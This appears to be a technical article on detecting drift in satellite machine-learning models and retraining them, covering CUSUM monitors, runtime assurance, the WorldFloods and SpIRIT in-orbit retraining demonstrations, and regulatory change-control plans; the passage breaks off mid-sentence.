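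Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures what engineers want to know. A model can be unsure about an ambiguous but familiar kind of image and confidently wrong about a new one. In one experiment, they trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. Training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

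The tests also showed that the features that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar image are often useless for detecting another. This is a serious limitation for a rover trained to sort rocks, because engineers can't know in advance which kinds it will encounter.

Data from the deployed machine can help detect degradation. Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, use a model's internal activity to sort unlabelled field images into familiar and unfamiliar, then train a detector on the result. In 13 of the 17 set-ups they tested with satellite images, the automatic sorting was nearly as good as it could be. The method can't protect a satellite on its first day because it needs field images.

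### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

Any of these monitors can produce one number a day, such as the percentage of images with low confidence. A slow decline may never push a single day's number far enough to cause an alarm. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is today's number and μ₀ is its normal average. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and engineers often set k to half the smallest change they want to catch. The sum starts at 0 and can't fall below it, so a long good period can't offset a later decline.

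Suppose 5% of images normally have low confidence, so μ₀ = 5, and the engineers choose k = 1 and h = 6. Each day, the rule adds x_t − 6.

| Day | Low-confidence images, x_t (%) | x_t − 6 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | +2 | 7, alarm |

An alarm triggered by any single day above 10% would have missed this change. CUSUM needs to store only one number, which even a very old computer can do, and the machine can include that number in its telemetry.

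This version detects only rises, so engineers run a second sum for falls. It is also slow to detect a change smaller than k, and may take years. Engineers should set μ₀ from the first good weeks in operation and keep it fixed, since updating it would hide a gradual decline. They should allow for the seasons separately. A rule that tracks an average offers no guarantee of detecting changes that leave the average unchanged, a limit that *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) notes for all detectors built around one statistic. For example, if half the images become brighter and half darker, their average brightness may stay the same.

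### False alarms over ten years

A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate sounds strict. Over ten years, however, it runs about 3,650 times:

3,650 × 0.01 ≈ 37 false alarms

If the model degrades twice in that time and the test catches both, only 2 of 39 alarms are real, or about 5%. With 20 such tests on different parts of the machine, the operators would get a false alarm every five days on average and would probably start to ignore alarms.

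To expect only one false alarm in ten years, the operator would have to lower the daily false-alarm rate to about 0.03%. If the daily numbers follow a bell curve, the threshold then rises from 2.3 to about 3.5 standard deviations above normal, so the test misses more small declines. Raising h in CUSUM likewise reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets each day that the new data will look unusual. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. If the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% for the whole stream, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains. Over ten years, this is far stricter than a limit of 1% a day.

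A common form of this test ranks each new value among all those seen so far. After a change, the new values join the comparison group and begin to look normal, which weakens the evidence. This problem matters for a machine that may run normally for years before it drifts, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) address it. But their guarantees cover only false alarms, meaning those raised when nothing has changed. Winter is a real change, so an alarm about it doesn't count as false, even if the model still works well in snow.

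### When the model chooses the evidence

Many satellites take more images than they can send, so engineers let a learned model rank the images. If that model drifts, it may give important images low scores, and the satellite then delays or deletes them. It may also give worthless images high scores, which then fill the downlink. Either way, operators receive fewer of the images that would reveal the problem. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, call this a "self-blinding loop".

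The Orbit-AWARE design always keeps some images that the model did not choose in a protected part of memory. Simple monitors track the images' features, the model's outputs and the contents of the transmission queue. If their combined readings indicate that the model's ranking of images may be unreliable, the satellite keeps more independent samples and protects unusual images without waiting for proof of degradation, because it can easily undo these steps but can't recover a deleted image.

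A software agent then examines the evidence and proposes what to send, and fixed rules determine whether it may send it. Staff on the ground label the images, retrain the model and sign the new version. The satellite runs this version in shadow mode or with restricted powers until it passes an admission gate, a test required before a changed model may act. The old version stays available for rollback.

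The team tested Orbit-AWARE on 577 satellite images of a wildfire in southern California. Of these, 130 counted as critical because they showed at least one building that was destroyed or had major damage. The ranking model had trained on other disasters. The simulated downlink could carry only 58 images, and the team compared five ways of choosing them.

| Method | Critical images delivered |
|---|---|
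| Always follow the model's ranking | 32 |
| Reserve a fixed share for images the model did not choose | 28 |
| Follow a fixed rule after an alarm | 35 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| An oracle that knows the labels | 54 |

Orbit-AWARE delivered 14% more critical images than the rule-based method. A random choice would have delivered about 13 critical images, so even the drifting model was much better than no ranking. Reserving a fixed share of the downlink for independent samples delivered four fewer critical images than relying on the model, but the samples are still worth having for the evidence they provide.

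### How much the replay proves

The drift in this test was artificial. The images and scores were real, but Geng and colleagues used the labels to order the images from those the model ranked correctly to those it ranked wrongly, which made the ranking worsen steadily. From the first of 18 time windows to the last, the average score of critical images fell from 0.9995 to 0.40, while that of the other images rose from 0.12 to 0.9998. Such a smooth decline is easier to detect early than a sudden or irregular one.

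Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. Orbit-AWARE responded in window 3, but the rule-based method responded only in window 17, when the replay was almost over. The difference was only five images in a single replay of one fire, and a rule with a more sensitive trigger might have removed much of it.

The team also combined image delivery (weighted 60%) and model improvement (weighted 40%) into one score. Orbit-AWARE scored 48.4 and the rule-based method 44.7. Delivery accounts for 41.4 and 36.2 of those points, respectively, which leaves 7.0 for Orbit-AWARE's model improvement and 8.5 for the rule-based method's. The rule-based method therefore ended with the slightly better model. By the team's formula, its AUROC would be about 0.71, compared with 0.696 for Orbit-AWARE. AUROC here is the chance that a model scores a random critical image above a random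 noncritical one.

The admission gate's decision was also questionable. Once the ground had received 48 images, the gate compared each new model with the old one on all the images received so far. A new model could pass if its AUROC was no more than 0.05 below the old model's.

| Images received | Change in AUROC on those images | Decision | AUROC on the full audit (old model: 0.631) |
|---|---|---|---|
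| 48 | −0.107 | Reject | 0.651 |
| 58 | −0.033 | Accept | 0.696 |

The gate rejected a model that was slightly better than the old one on the full audit. It then accepted one that was clearly better on the audit but looked slightly worse on the visible images, and it did so only because the gate allows a small apparent loss.

There were too few visible images for such a fine comparison. With 40 critical and 18 noncritical images, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the tolerance. Testing both models on the same images cancels some of this error, but much may remain. The images were not a random sample either, since 69% were critical, compared with 23% of the full set. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, but it does depend on which images of each kind reach the ground.

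A gate that accepts or rejects model updates needs a set of randomly chosen, labelled images kept out of training, and it needs more of them when the result is uncertain. It should also compare each new model with the best earlier one. If each update is compared only with the one before and may score 0.05 lower, small losses can add up over several updates.

The retrained model was accepted only after the 58th image had used up the downlink budget, so it never chose an image in this test. The 40 deliveries are evidence for early protection and careful selection, but they don't show whether the retrained model would have chosen better.

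### What to do after an alarm

Operators can rarely tell from an alarm whether wear, new surroundings or an attacker caused it. The response that needs the fewest resources is to collect more evidence by sending down extra randomly chosen images. If the model sorts data, the operator can also stop it from deleting anything while people label those images. The model can still rank data for transmission, so a mistake causes a delay but no permanent loss.

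A model that steers needs a faster response, because a satellite can start to tumble long before its next contact. Runtime assurance is a check on board that compares every command from the learned controller with preset safety limits. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe a version that switches between two controllers:

- If the learned controller's command would keep the spacecraft within its limits, carry it out.
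- Otherwise, carry out the command of a trusted backup controller.

Another version changes the learned command only as much as necessary to stay within the limits. The limits can cover temperature, battery charge, turning speed and the distance to other spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a rudimentary form of this idea. Safe mode protects the spacecraft but interrupts the mission, while a more precise backup may let the mission continue.

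The check has to hand control to the backup before the spacecraft reaches a limit. Suppose a camera must point at least 30° away from the Sun, and the satellite is turning it towards the Sun at 0.5° per second. If the backup can slow the turn by 0.01° per second every second, stopping takes 0.5² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 12.5°. The backup must therefore take over at 42.5° from the Sun, or earlier to allow for measurement errors. If worn wheels later provide only half the braking force, stopping takes 25°, and taking over at 42.5° is too late. Operators therefore have to update the takeover angle as the hardware ages, just as they update the model.

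*LeLaR* describes a simple form of this protection on a small German satellite that ran a learned controller. A "Safety Cage" compared telemetry with preset limits and could turn the learned controller off, leaving the satellite in a safe idle state. Lu et al. (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, report that the learned controller pointed the satellite to within 1° on each axis in all seven trials, while the standard controller, which was designed for much less precision, did so in three. A backup can be less precise than the controller it replaces if it is dependable.

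Lu et al. point out that runtime assurance works only if the monitor is correct, the backup is safe and switching to the backup does no harm. A shared sensor can undermine all three conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that uses the same corrupted camera data as the controller can repeat the controller's mistakes. An unsafe backup destroyed the telescope Hitomi, whose safe mode had the wrong thruster settings.

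The learned controller may also come to rely on the check. Hobbs and colleagues found that controllers trained with runtime assurance switched on tended to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised every intervention. Operators should therefore count the interventions each day, and this count is a good input for CUSUM. A rise over several months may mean the controller is drifting, even if the spacecraft has never broken a limit.

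### When there is no safe fallback

In some situations, a system that detects a fault has no safe state to switch to. A lander halfway through its descent can't stop and wait for instructions, and a vehicle under sea ice may be unable to surface. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the simpler example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can put down only if there is a suitable surface within reach.

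Researchers have tried to find fallbacks when they are needed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system called FORTRESS, in which large general-purpose models help a mobile robot plan an escape. The system treats a plan as safe if it avoids known kinds of failure, so it offers little protection against unknown ones. Few old spacecraft computers could run such a model.

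A better solution is to plan the task so that doing nothing remains safe for as long as possible. Hobbs and colleagues require a spacecraft inspecting another one to follow paths that would avoid a collision even if its thrusters failed. The inspecting spacecraft can also wait on an elliptical path around the other craft without using fuel. A lander has no such path once it starts its descent, so the operator has to check the monitors beforehand and postpone the landing if they show a problem. During the descent, a learned controller is hard to justify unless a simpler one, using separate sensors, can finish the landing from any point.

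## Retraining on the ground and sending the new model up

When a monitor's alarm turns out to be real, the operator needs a better model. Operators usually plan to train it on Earth, where computers are fast and experts can label images. *Intelligent Spectrum Management in Satellite Communications* (2025) lists thorough testing and easier version control among the advantages of ground training. The main drawback is that every improvement must be sent up over a low-bandwidth link. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes flight systems that update their models as rare.

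### One cycle, step by step

A satellite with a cloud detector might have a downlink of 9,600 bits per second, an uplink of 1,000, and six ten-minute passes a day. The operator might request 200 images of 150 kilobytes each. The engineers would use half of the request, images the model flagged as unfamiliar, for training. They would use the other half, a random sample, only for testing.

An expert marks the clouds in each image, which might take ten minutes. The engineers then train the model on both the old and new images and convert it to the format the satellite's processor uses. Conversion often rounds the weights to save memory, which can change some answers, so the engineers have to test the converted model as well as the original. They run the converted model on a ground copy of the satellite's computer to check its answers, memory use and running time.

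Operators then send up the new weights like any other signed update, and the satellite stores them in a second slot beside the old ones. At first the new model runs in shadow mode, while the satellite acts only on the old model's output.

Shadow mode also reduces the number of images that must be sent down and labeled to compare the two models. When the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the operator needs only the images on which they disagree to tell which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 images. The satellite sends down only those 100, and an expert finds that the new model was right on 65 and the old one on 35. The new model's accuracy on all 1,000 is therefore (65 − 35) ÷ 1,000 = 3 percentage points higher. The operator then activates the new model and keeps the old one for rollback.

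| Step | Contact with the satellite | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Send down 200 images | 42 passes | 7 days |
| Label them | none | 5 working days |
| Retrain, convert and test | none | 3 days |
| Send up a 540-kilobyte model | 8 passes | 2 days |
| Run in shadow mode, then send down and label 100 disagreements | 21 passes | 6 days |

These invented but plausible figures add up to a little over three weeks, most of it spent downloading and labelling images. With a 15-megabyte model, however, the upload alone would take 200 passes, or 33 days.

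Shadow mode is a weaker test for a model that steers the satellite. The old controller's commands still determine where the satellite points next, so the new controller is never tested on the results of its own commands. It can match the old one on every small correction and still be unstable when it takes over. The operator therefore also needs simulator tests and a short trial with a backup controller ready.

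### Making the upload smaller

Upload times vary greatly between satellites. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026) gives measurements from a working satellite in low orbit, where a 528-megabyte image model would take about 5.9 minutes to send at roughly 12 megabits per second. The paper still treats the upload as a bottleneck, because one contact is too short to update a whole constellation. At 9,600 bits per second, the same file would need five days of continuous contact.

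Sending only the differences between versions can shorten the upload. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes SateLight, a system that does this for complete applications on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2. It cut transmission time by 57% on average and by 91% at best, and every update arrived correctly. But these results cover a mix of applications, and the savings may be smaller for a retrained model. Ordinary training changes almost every weight slightly, so a patch may be nearly as large as the full file.

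Engineers can avoid this by deciding before training which weights may change. Du (2023) found a way to adapt a cloud detector to a new satellite's camera by sending as little as 1% of the weights of ResNet50, a widely used image network with about 25 million weights. That 1% would take up about 1 megabyte, compared with about 100 for the whole network. NASA describes a similar approach for large general-purpose models, where the main model stays on board unchanged and operators upload a small extra part for each new task. Both approaches work only if the fixed part still extracts useful information from the images. If the camera has degraded badly, engineers may have to retrain the whole model.

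### WorldFloods, the first demonstration

Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues were the first to show that operators could retrain a satellite's model on its own images and run the new version in orbit (*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, 2023). Their software, WorldFloods, marks each part of an image as water, land or cloud. It flew on a carrier spacecraft that D-Orbit launched on 30 June 2021.

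The team had trained its models on images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites. These images show details 10 metres across and include infrared light, which makes water easy to recognise. The carrier's camera resembled a webcam, with no infrared, no calibration and a resolution of about 1 kilometre. A model trained on the visible part of the Sentinel-2 data produced mostly random noise on this camera's images.

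To avoid labelling, the team first tried adjusting the colours of one camera's images to match the other's, and retraining on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the coarser resolution. Neither worked well enough, so they downloaded four of the camera's own images, outlined water, land and cloud by hand, and cut the images into 5,048 overlapping tiles for training.

That number makes the dataset sound larger than it was. Each image measured 2,500 by 1,950 pixels and each tile 256 by 256, so an average pixel appeared in about 17 tiles. A random split would have put nearly identical tiles in both the training and the test data, so the team trained on three images and tested on the fourth, repeating the process until each image had served once as the test.

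The models' accuracy was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the model and the expert marked as water divided by the area that either marked. The original models scored very low on images from the new camera. The retrained models scored about as high as the original models had on Sentinel-2 images, or higher. Models that started from the old weights did no better than models trained from scratch, probably because the two cameras had so little in common.

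Uploaded packets had to be under 500 kilobytes, which limited the choice of model. Two candidates took up 8.3 and 15 megabytes after conversion, so the team chose a simple five-layer network of about 540 kilobytes and sent its weights in compressed form. They changed only the weights and left the surrounding software, which they had already tested, as it was. The new model then mapped water in an image it had not been trained on. The map was good overall but showed some false water in one corner, where the lens darkened the image.

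The mission also provided a check on the ground copy. The team ran another model on the same large Sentinel-2 image on the ground copy and in orbit, and the two water maps agreed on more than 99.99% of the area. The job took 1,091 seconds on the ground and 913 in orbit, so the ground copy gave only a rough estimate of running time. Running time mattered because the satellite allowed only 600 seconds of continuous processing at a time, and the software had to save its progress and resume in the next window.

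WorldFloods shows that the whole cycle can work with very few labels when the original model is nearly useless. The team made only one correction, for a mismatch that had existed since launch, so the work doesn't show how to maintain a model that already performs well.

### Mission Persistence

Persistence, the small satellite that Mission Control launched on 23 June 2025, was meant to repeat the cycle for a year. For each update, engineers upload a patch file and schedule a separate time for the satellite to apply it. They can update the rest of the payload's software the same way.

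Bonham-Carter and colleagues describe the tests a model has to pass before it flies. The training images must resemble the satellite's own in resolution, altitude and viewing direction, and must include every class the model is supposed to recognise. The model must be at least 70% accurate on labelled test images, and must run on a copy of the flight hardware with the latest flight software.

The 70% requirement is easy to apply but weak. The pre-launch model, which sorts images into eleven classes, was 86.9% accurate, so a retrained version could lose almost 17 points and still pass. A model could also pass while failing on an entire class. Snow images make up about 1.6% of the dataset (2,953 of 189,159). If the test images have the same proportions, a model that misses all the snow loses at most 1.6 points. It would be safer to set a minimum score for each class and require the new model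 to do at least as well as the one in orbit.

The team also simulated later retraining. They divided the pre-launch images into four blocks from different seasons, trained the model on the first, and tested it on the first and second. They then continued training on the second block, tested on the second and third, and so on. Accuracy had to level off above 70%.

The model improved as it saw more blocks, but its accuracy on the next, unseen block fell at the first update and rose at the second. Bonham-Carter and colleagues suggest that it rose because the model had by then seen three-quarters of the training data. They also point out that the blocks were not a true record over time. The simulation is therefore a reasonable test of the retraining software and of seasonal change, but it does not include the effects of an ageing camera.

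*Advancing Canadian wildfire technology through onboard processing and on the ground collaboration* (Heydrich, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports some results from orbit for two wildfire detectors that were on board at launch. The better one had reached 95% accuracy and an IoU of 0.65 on Sentinel-2 images. The IoU is more informative because fire covers so little of each image.

Both detectors were trained on infrared data, but the satellite's camera records only visible light. The team had also labelled its training data automatically, counting every pixel above a certain infrared brightness as fire. That rule can't label images without infrared, so the team needs a new labelling method as well as a new model. In December 2025 the satellite photographed smoke plumes over north-eastern Australia, and the team checks such sightings against public fire maps made from other satellites'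 data. Independent sources like these maps can replace some expert labelling, at least for events large enough for other satellites to see.

As of July 2026, Heydrich and colleagues listed upgrading the onboard models as future work. Mission Control does not appear to have published the planned comparison between retrained and unchanged models, although a year in orbit had passed by June 2026. So there is still no evidence from orbit that regular retraining works better than leaving a model unchanged.

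What the forthcoming comparison can show will depend on when the unchanged models were frozen. Bonham-Carter and colleagues describe them in one place as left in their pre-launch state and in another as frozen after commissioning, the first period of checks in orbit. If Mission Control froze them before launch, retraining could outperform them just by correcting the mismatch between cameras, as it did for WorldFloods. The comparison would show whether repeated updates are worth the effort only if the models were frozen after commissioning.

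### Choosing which images to label

Labelling and sending images take up most of the cycle, so the operator wants the model to learn as much as possible from each image. Banerjee and colleagues built a test that scores image-selection methods over a whole simulated mission. It measures the model's average performance across the mission and the share of images that needed labels.

The model estimated a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. It started with 300 training images of the spacecraft against empty space. It then received 100 batches of 20 images. Some images had Earth in the background or glare in the lens, and the number of faulty pixels grew over time. After each batch, a selection method chose images to label, and the model trained on them before the next batch arrived.

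Even selecting images at random improved the model. Selecting the images with the highest uncertainty worked better on average, but it can waste labels on near-duplicates. If ten images in a batch have the same glare, the model may be most uncertain about all ten, though labeling one or two would improve it nearly as much.

The team's own method accounts for this overlap. For each image, it calculates how strongly the uncertainty depends on each weight, which gives a list of numbers describing what the model would learn from that image's label. It then searches for a small group of images whose weighted sum comes close to the sum for the whole batch.

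In a simplified example with invented numbers, images A and B both show glare and have the lists (3, 0) and (2.7, 0), while image C shows Earth and has the list (0, 2). The lists add up to (5.7, 2). Picking the two most uncertain images would give A and B, which contribute nothing to the second number. The method instead picks A and C, because counting A 1.9 times and C once gives the exact total, with the extra weight on A accounting for B.

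Two features of the test make the reported saving of half the labels optimistic. Labels arrived immediately, while a real satellite would keep collecting images for weeks before the new model was ready. The team also wanted to measure the resources used in retraining, but its measure of resource use counts only labels, so the model could retrain after every batch without penalty. At 23 days per cycle, 100 updates would take more than six years, so a real operator would collect several batches before retraining.

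There should also be a reason to expect retraining to help. None of the methods changed the model's performance much on images with an empty background, like those in the original training set, so the labels had almost no benefit there.

### Why a retrained model forgets

A model trained only on new data can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers retrain a cloud detector only on winter images, they change weights that it also uses for summer images, and the training loss doesn't penalize new mistakes on the summer images.

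A common remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples with the new. With n new examples and m old ones, training minimises

(1/(n + m)) × [sum of the losses on the n new examples + sum of the losses on the m old examples]

so a change that ruins the old answers now raises the average. A larger m protects old abilities better but takes more storage and computing.

De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025), in *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, tested this at ESA on real spacecraft telemetry. Their model forecasts the next few values of each channel, such as a temperature or voltage, so that a monitoring system can raise an alarm if the real values differ too much from the forecast.

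The data came from a public ESA collection. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) describes the collection's two missions, which together have 176 channels and 17.5 years of records. Experts marked 844 events and classed 148 of them as anomalies, according to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026). De Canio and colleagues used data from the longer mission, which covers 14 years.

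They updated the model every month, training on the first three weeks and testing on the last. They compared three sets of training data: everything recorded so far, the latest month only, and the latest month plus a replay buffer of randomly chosen older data, with the buffer size set at 10%. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Training data | Group 13 (5 channels) | Subsystem 6 (42 channels) | Target channels (56 channels) |
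|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 0.1018 | 0.2981 | 0.2766 |
| Latest month only | 0.3901 | 1.1852 | 0.8427 |
| Latest month plus replay | 0.0920 | 0.2972 | 0.3276 |

Training on the latest month alone used 90% less memory than full retraining on all the data, but its errors were three to four times as large. Replay used about 72% less memory than full retraining. Its error was 10% lower than full retraining's on Group 13, practically the same on Subsystem 6, and 18% higher on the target channels, which operators monitor for anomalies.

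One possible explanation is that old data had become misleading in some channels. De Canio and colleagues name Group 13 and Subsystem 6 among the parts of the dataset with severe concept drift (also called concept shift). Full retraining keeps all the outdated examples, while replay keeps only a few. The extra history may have been more useful on the broader set of target channels. This is a guess, and the study reports no repeated runs, which would show how much the errors vary by chance.

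The test also measures forgetting only indirectly. If each test week came from the same month as the model's latest training data, as the description suggests, the large errors may be partly due to the model having only three weeks of data to learn from. A direct test would check the model on earlier months. The study also evaluated forecasts, not alarms, so it doesn't show how many more faults a better forecast would catch.

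Image data give some support for keeping old examples. Woelki, of the wildfire-monitoring company OroraTech, compared cloud detectors on one mission's heat images. A detector trained on public data from another source was 83.0% accurate, one trained on the mission's own images 88.9%, and one trained on both 91.0%.

For a single satellite whose model is trained on the ground, storage is cheap, and training on all the old and new data is a sensible default. Replay, which trains on the new data plus a sample of the old, becomes attractive when an operator maintains models for many spacecraft, as ESA expects to, or when training has to run on board. With either method, engineers should remove old examples that are no longer accurate because the hardware has worn.

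### Approving a model that will change

Regulators have traditionally approved one fixed version of a product. A three-week cycle would be impossible if every retrained model needed a new application. Medicine has the most developed solution to this problem. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

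The FDA finalised its guidance for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, and a satellite operator could write the same three for a fire detector:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example for a satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | New weights for the same network, trained on the satellite's own images |
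| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update | 400 random labelled images, a minimum score for each class, two weeks in shadow mode |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Missed fires if the new model forgets a season, controlled by tests on a full year of images |

The FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. A plan to "improve the model as needed" would not qualify. The scheme applies only to medical devices, so satellite operators can use it as an example but don't have to follow it.

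Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later training data, as can happen when a satellite's model chooses its own training images.

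Most models on satellites probably fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk categories include medical devices and safety components in electricity and water supply, but don't list satellites. The Act also exempts systems built only for defence or for scientific research. As adopted in 2024, its rules were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so companies should check the timetable in force.

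The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which ESA, national agencies and industry agree on common standards, published a machine-learning handbook in late 2024. It advises on how to develop learned models for space and qualify them, which means showing that they are fit to fly. The handbook contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a supplier has to follow it only if the contract demands it.

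The operator and its customers usually decide whether a retrained model may act. They should agree on a change plan before launch, while the engineers who built the model are still available to write it. The plan should name someone who can authorise a change it doesn't list, because a camera failure in the eighth year may require a different kind of model.

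## Training on the machine itself

Sending images down and labelling them took up most of the three-week cycle in the ground-training example. If a satellite trains its own model, the images can stay on board and nobody has to send new weights up. Far from Earth, exchanging that much data may be impossible, according to *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022), so a deep-space probe may have to adapt on its own. The main obstacles are power and heat. Many small satellites run on a few watts and have no air around them to carry heat away.

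Even then, the satellite needs a starting model from Earth, because training an image model from scratch takes far more data and power than a small satellite has. It also needs someone on Earth to decide whether the new model may act. Above all, it needs labels, since a model that learns from its own answers tends to repeat its mistakes. *Fast Model Inference and Training On-Board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to get labels without an expert marking each image: the instrument can carry a sample whose appearance is known, the satellite can photograph a place whose state is known, or a better-equipped satellite can supply the answers.

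ESA's OPS-SAT satellite was an early test of onboard training. Labrèche's *OPS-SAT OrbitAI* describes fault-detection models that learned in flight and could help keep sunlight out of the camera lens. The highest reported balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes) was 89%. Růžička's team then trained a cloud detector on a D-Orbit carrier spacecraft. An unchanged network called RaVAEn compressed each small image tile to 128 numbers, and the satellite trained a classifier with only 129 weights on those numbers. One pass through the 1,305 training tiles took about 0.09 seconds, and the classifier's F1 was 0.956. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes this as a step towards models that adapt when a sensor drifts. But the tiles came from labelled Sentinel-2 images, so the satellite was not yet learning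 from its own camera. The classifier's 129 weights would also fit into about 500 bytes, which an operator could upload in about four seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

### SpIRIT and the weather records

Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues retrained the cloud detector on the Australian satellite SpIRIT with images from its own camera, almost all of which stayed on board. They described the work in 2026 in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*. The detector was a compact network of about 2.5 million weights. The team had trained it before launch on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, counting a tile as cloudy if cloud covered more than 20% of it. On 128 images from orbit, its AUROC was 0.555, barely better than guessing.

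For each image, the satellite sent down the model's score, the time and the location of the image's centre. The team looked up that time and place in ERA5, a global record of past weather that a European forecasting centre computes from observations and a weather model. They took the cloud cover, in percent, at 36 points in a square grid reaching one degree from the centre in each direction. Then they calculated the average μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the points differ:

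μ = (c₁ + … + c₃₆) ÷ 36

σ = √([(c₁ − μ)² + … + (c₃₆ − μ)²] ÷ 36)

The team labeled an image cloudy if μ was above 20. They trusted the label only if σ was below 20, and otherwise had the satellite send a thumbnail for a person to label. If all 36 points show 30% cloud, μ is 30 and σ is 0, so the label "cloudy" stands. If half the points show 0% and half show 60%, μ is still 30 but σ is also 30. A small error in the image's location could then put it in the clear area, so a person has to check. Weather records supplied 101 of the 128 labels and people supplied 27.

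The stability rule does not account for how close μ is to the limit. An image counts as cloudy if every point shows 21% and clear if every point shows 19%, although a weather record is unlikely to be that precise. One image later used for testing averaged 19.8%.

SpIRIT could train on only ten images per run, so the team picked those where the model and the weather record disagreed most. They first rescaled the model's scores to make them more realistic as probabilities, then ranked the images by

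disagreement = |rescaled score − μ/100|

All ten selected images were labeled clear, and the model had classified all ten as cloudy. The formula made such a one-sided selection very likely because 17 of the 20 test images had rescaled scores within 0.02 of 0.685. With a score near 0.7, a completely overcast image has a disagreement of about 0.3 and a cloudless one about 0.7, so the cloudless images rank first regardless of what the model has learned about clouds.

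The team sent up the ten labels, and the satellite trained only the network's last layer. Here f(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers calculate from image x, w is the list of weights in the last layer, and b is one further adjustable number. The model's probability of cloud is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·f(x) + b

The label y is 1 for cloudy and 0 for clear. A basic training step with learning rate η is

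w ← w − η(p − y)f(x)

b ← b − η(p − y)

If the model gives a clear image a probability of 0.7, the error p − y is 0.7, and the step lowers the weight on every feature that had a positive value in that image. SpIRIT set η to 0.001 and used a refinement called AdamW, which adjusts the size of each step according to earlier ones. It went through the ten images five times, taking 50 steps.

### What SpIRIT's radio could carry

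SpIRIT could send down about 1 megabyte a day and receive about 100 kilobytes, and its cloud detector shared both links with other experiments. Even with full use of both links, ordinary retraining would have been very slow.

| Data | Direction | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 full images of about 6.5 MB | down | 832 MB | about 830 days |
| 128 thumbnails of about 500 KB | down | 64 MB | 64 days |
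| The 27 thumbnails that people labelled | down | 13.5 MB | about 14 days |
| 2.5 million weights of 4 bytes | up | 10 MB | 100 days |
| Ten labels | up | a few bytes | almost none |

Labelling from weather records saved most of this time, and training on board saved much less because only the last layer changed. In the standard version of SpIRIT's network, that layer receives 1,024 features, so its weights take up about 4 kilobytes. The operators could have sent down the features of the ten images (about 41 kilobytes), trained the layer on Earth and sent it back within one day's allowance. Training on board would matter more if the whole network had to change, for instance if a damaged camera made the old features useless.

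The weather method also works only where an independent record covers the right time and place. A satellite looking for ships might use a record of ship positions, but few independent records cover the surroundings of a probe at Jupiter or a vehicle under sea ice.

### Did SpIRIT's model improve?

Joukhadar's team compared the old and new models on 20 images that the satellite had not trained on, 17 of them cloudy. F1 rose from 0.100 to 0.971. But a program that answered "cloudy" every time would find all 17 cloudy images, and 17 of its 20 answers would be right. Its precision would be 0.85 and its recall 1, so

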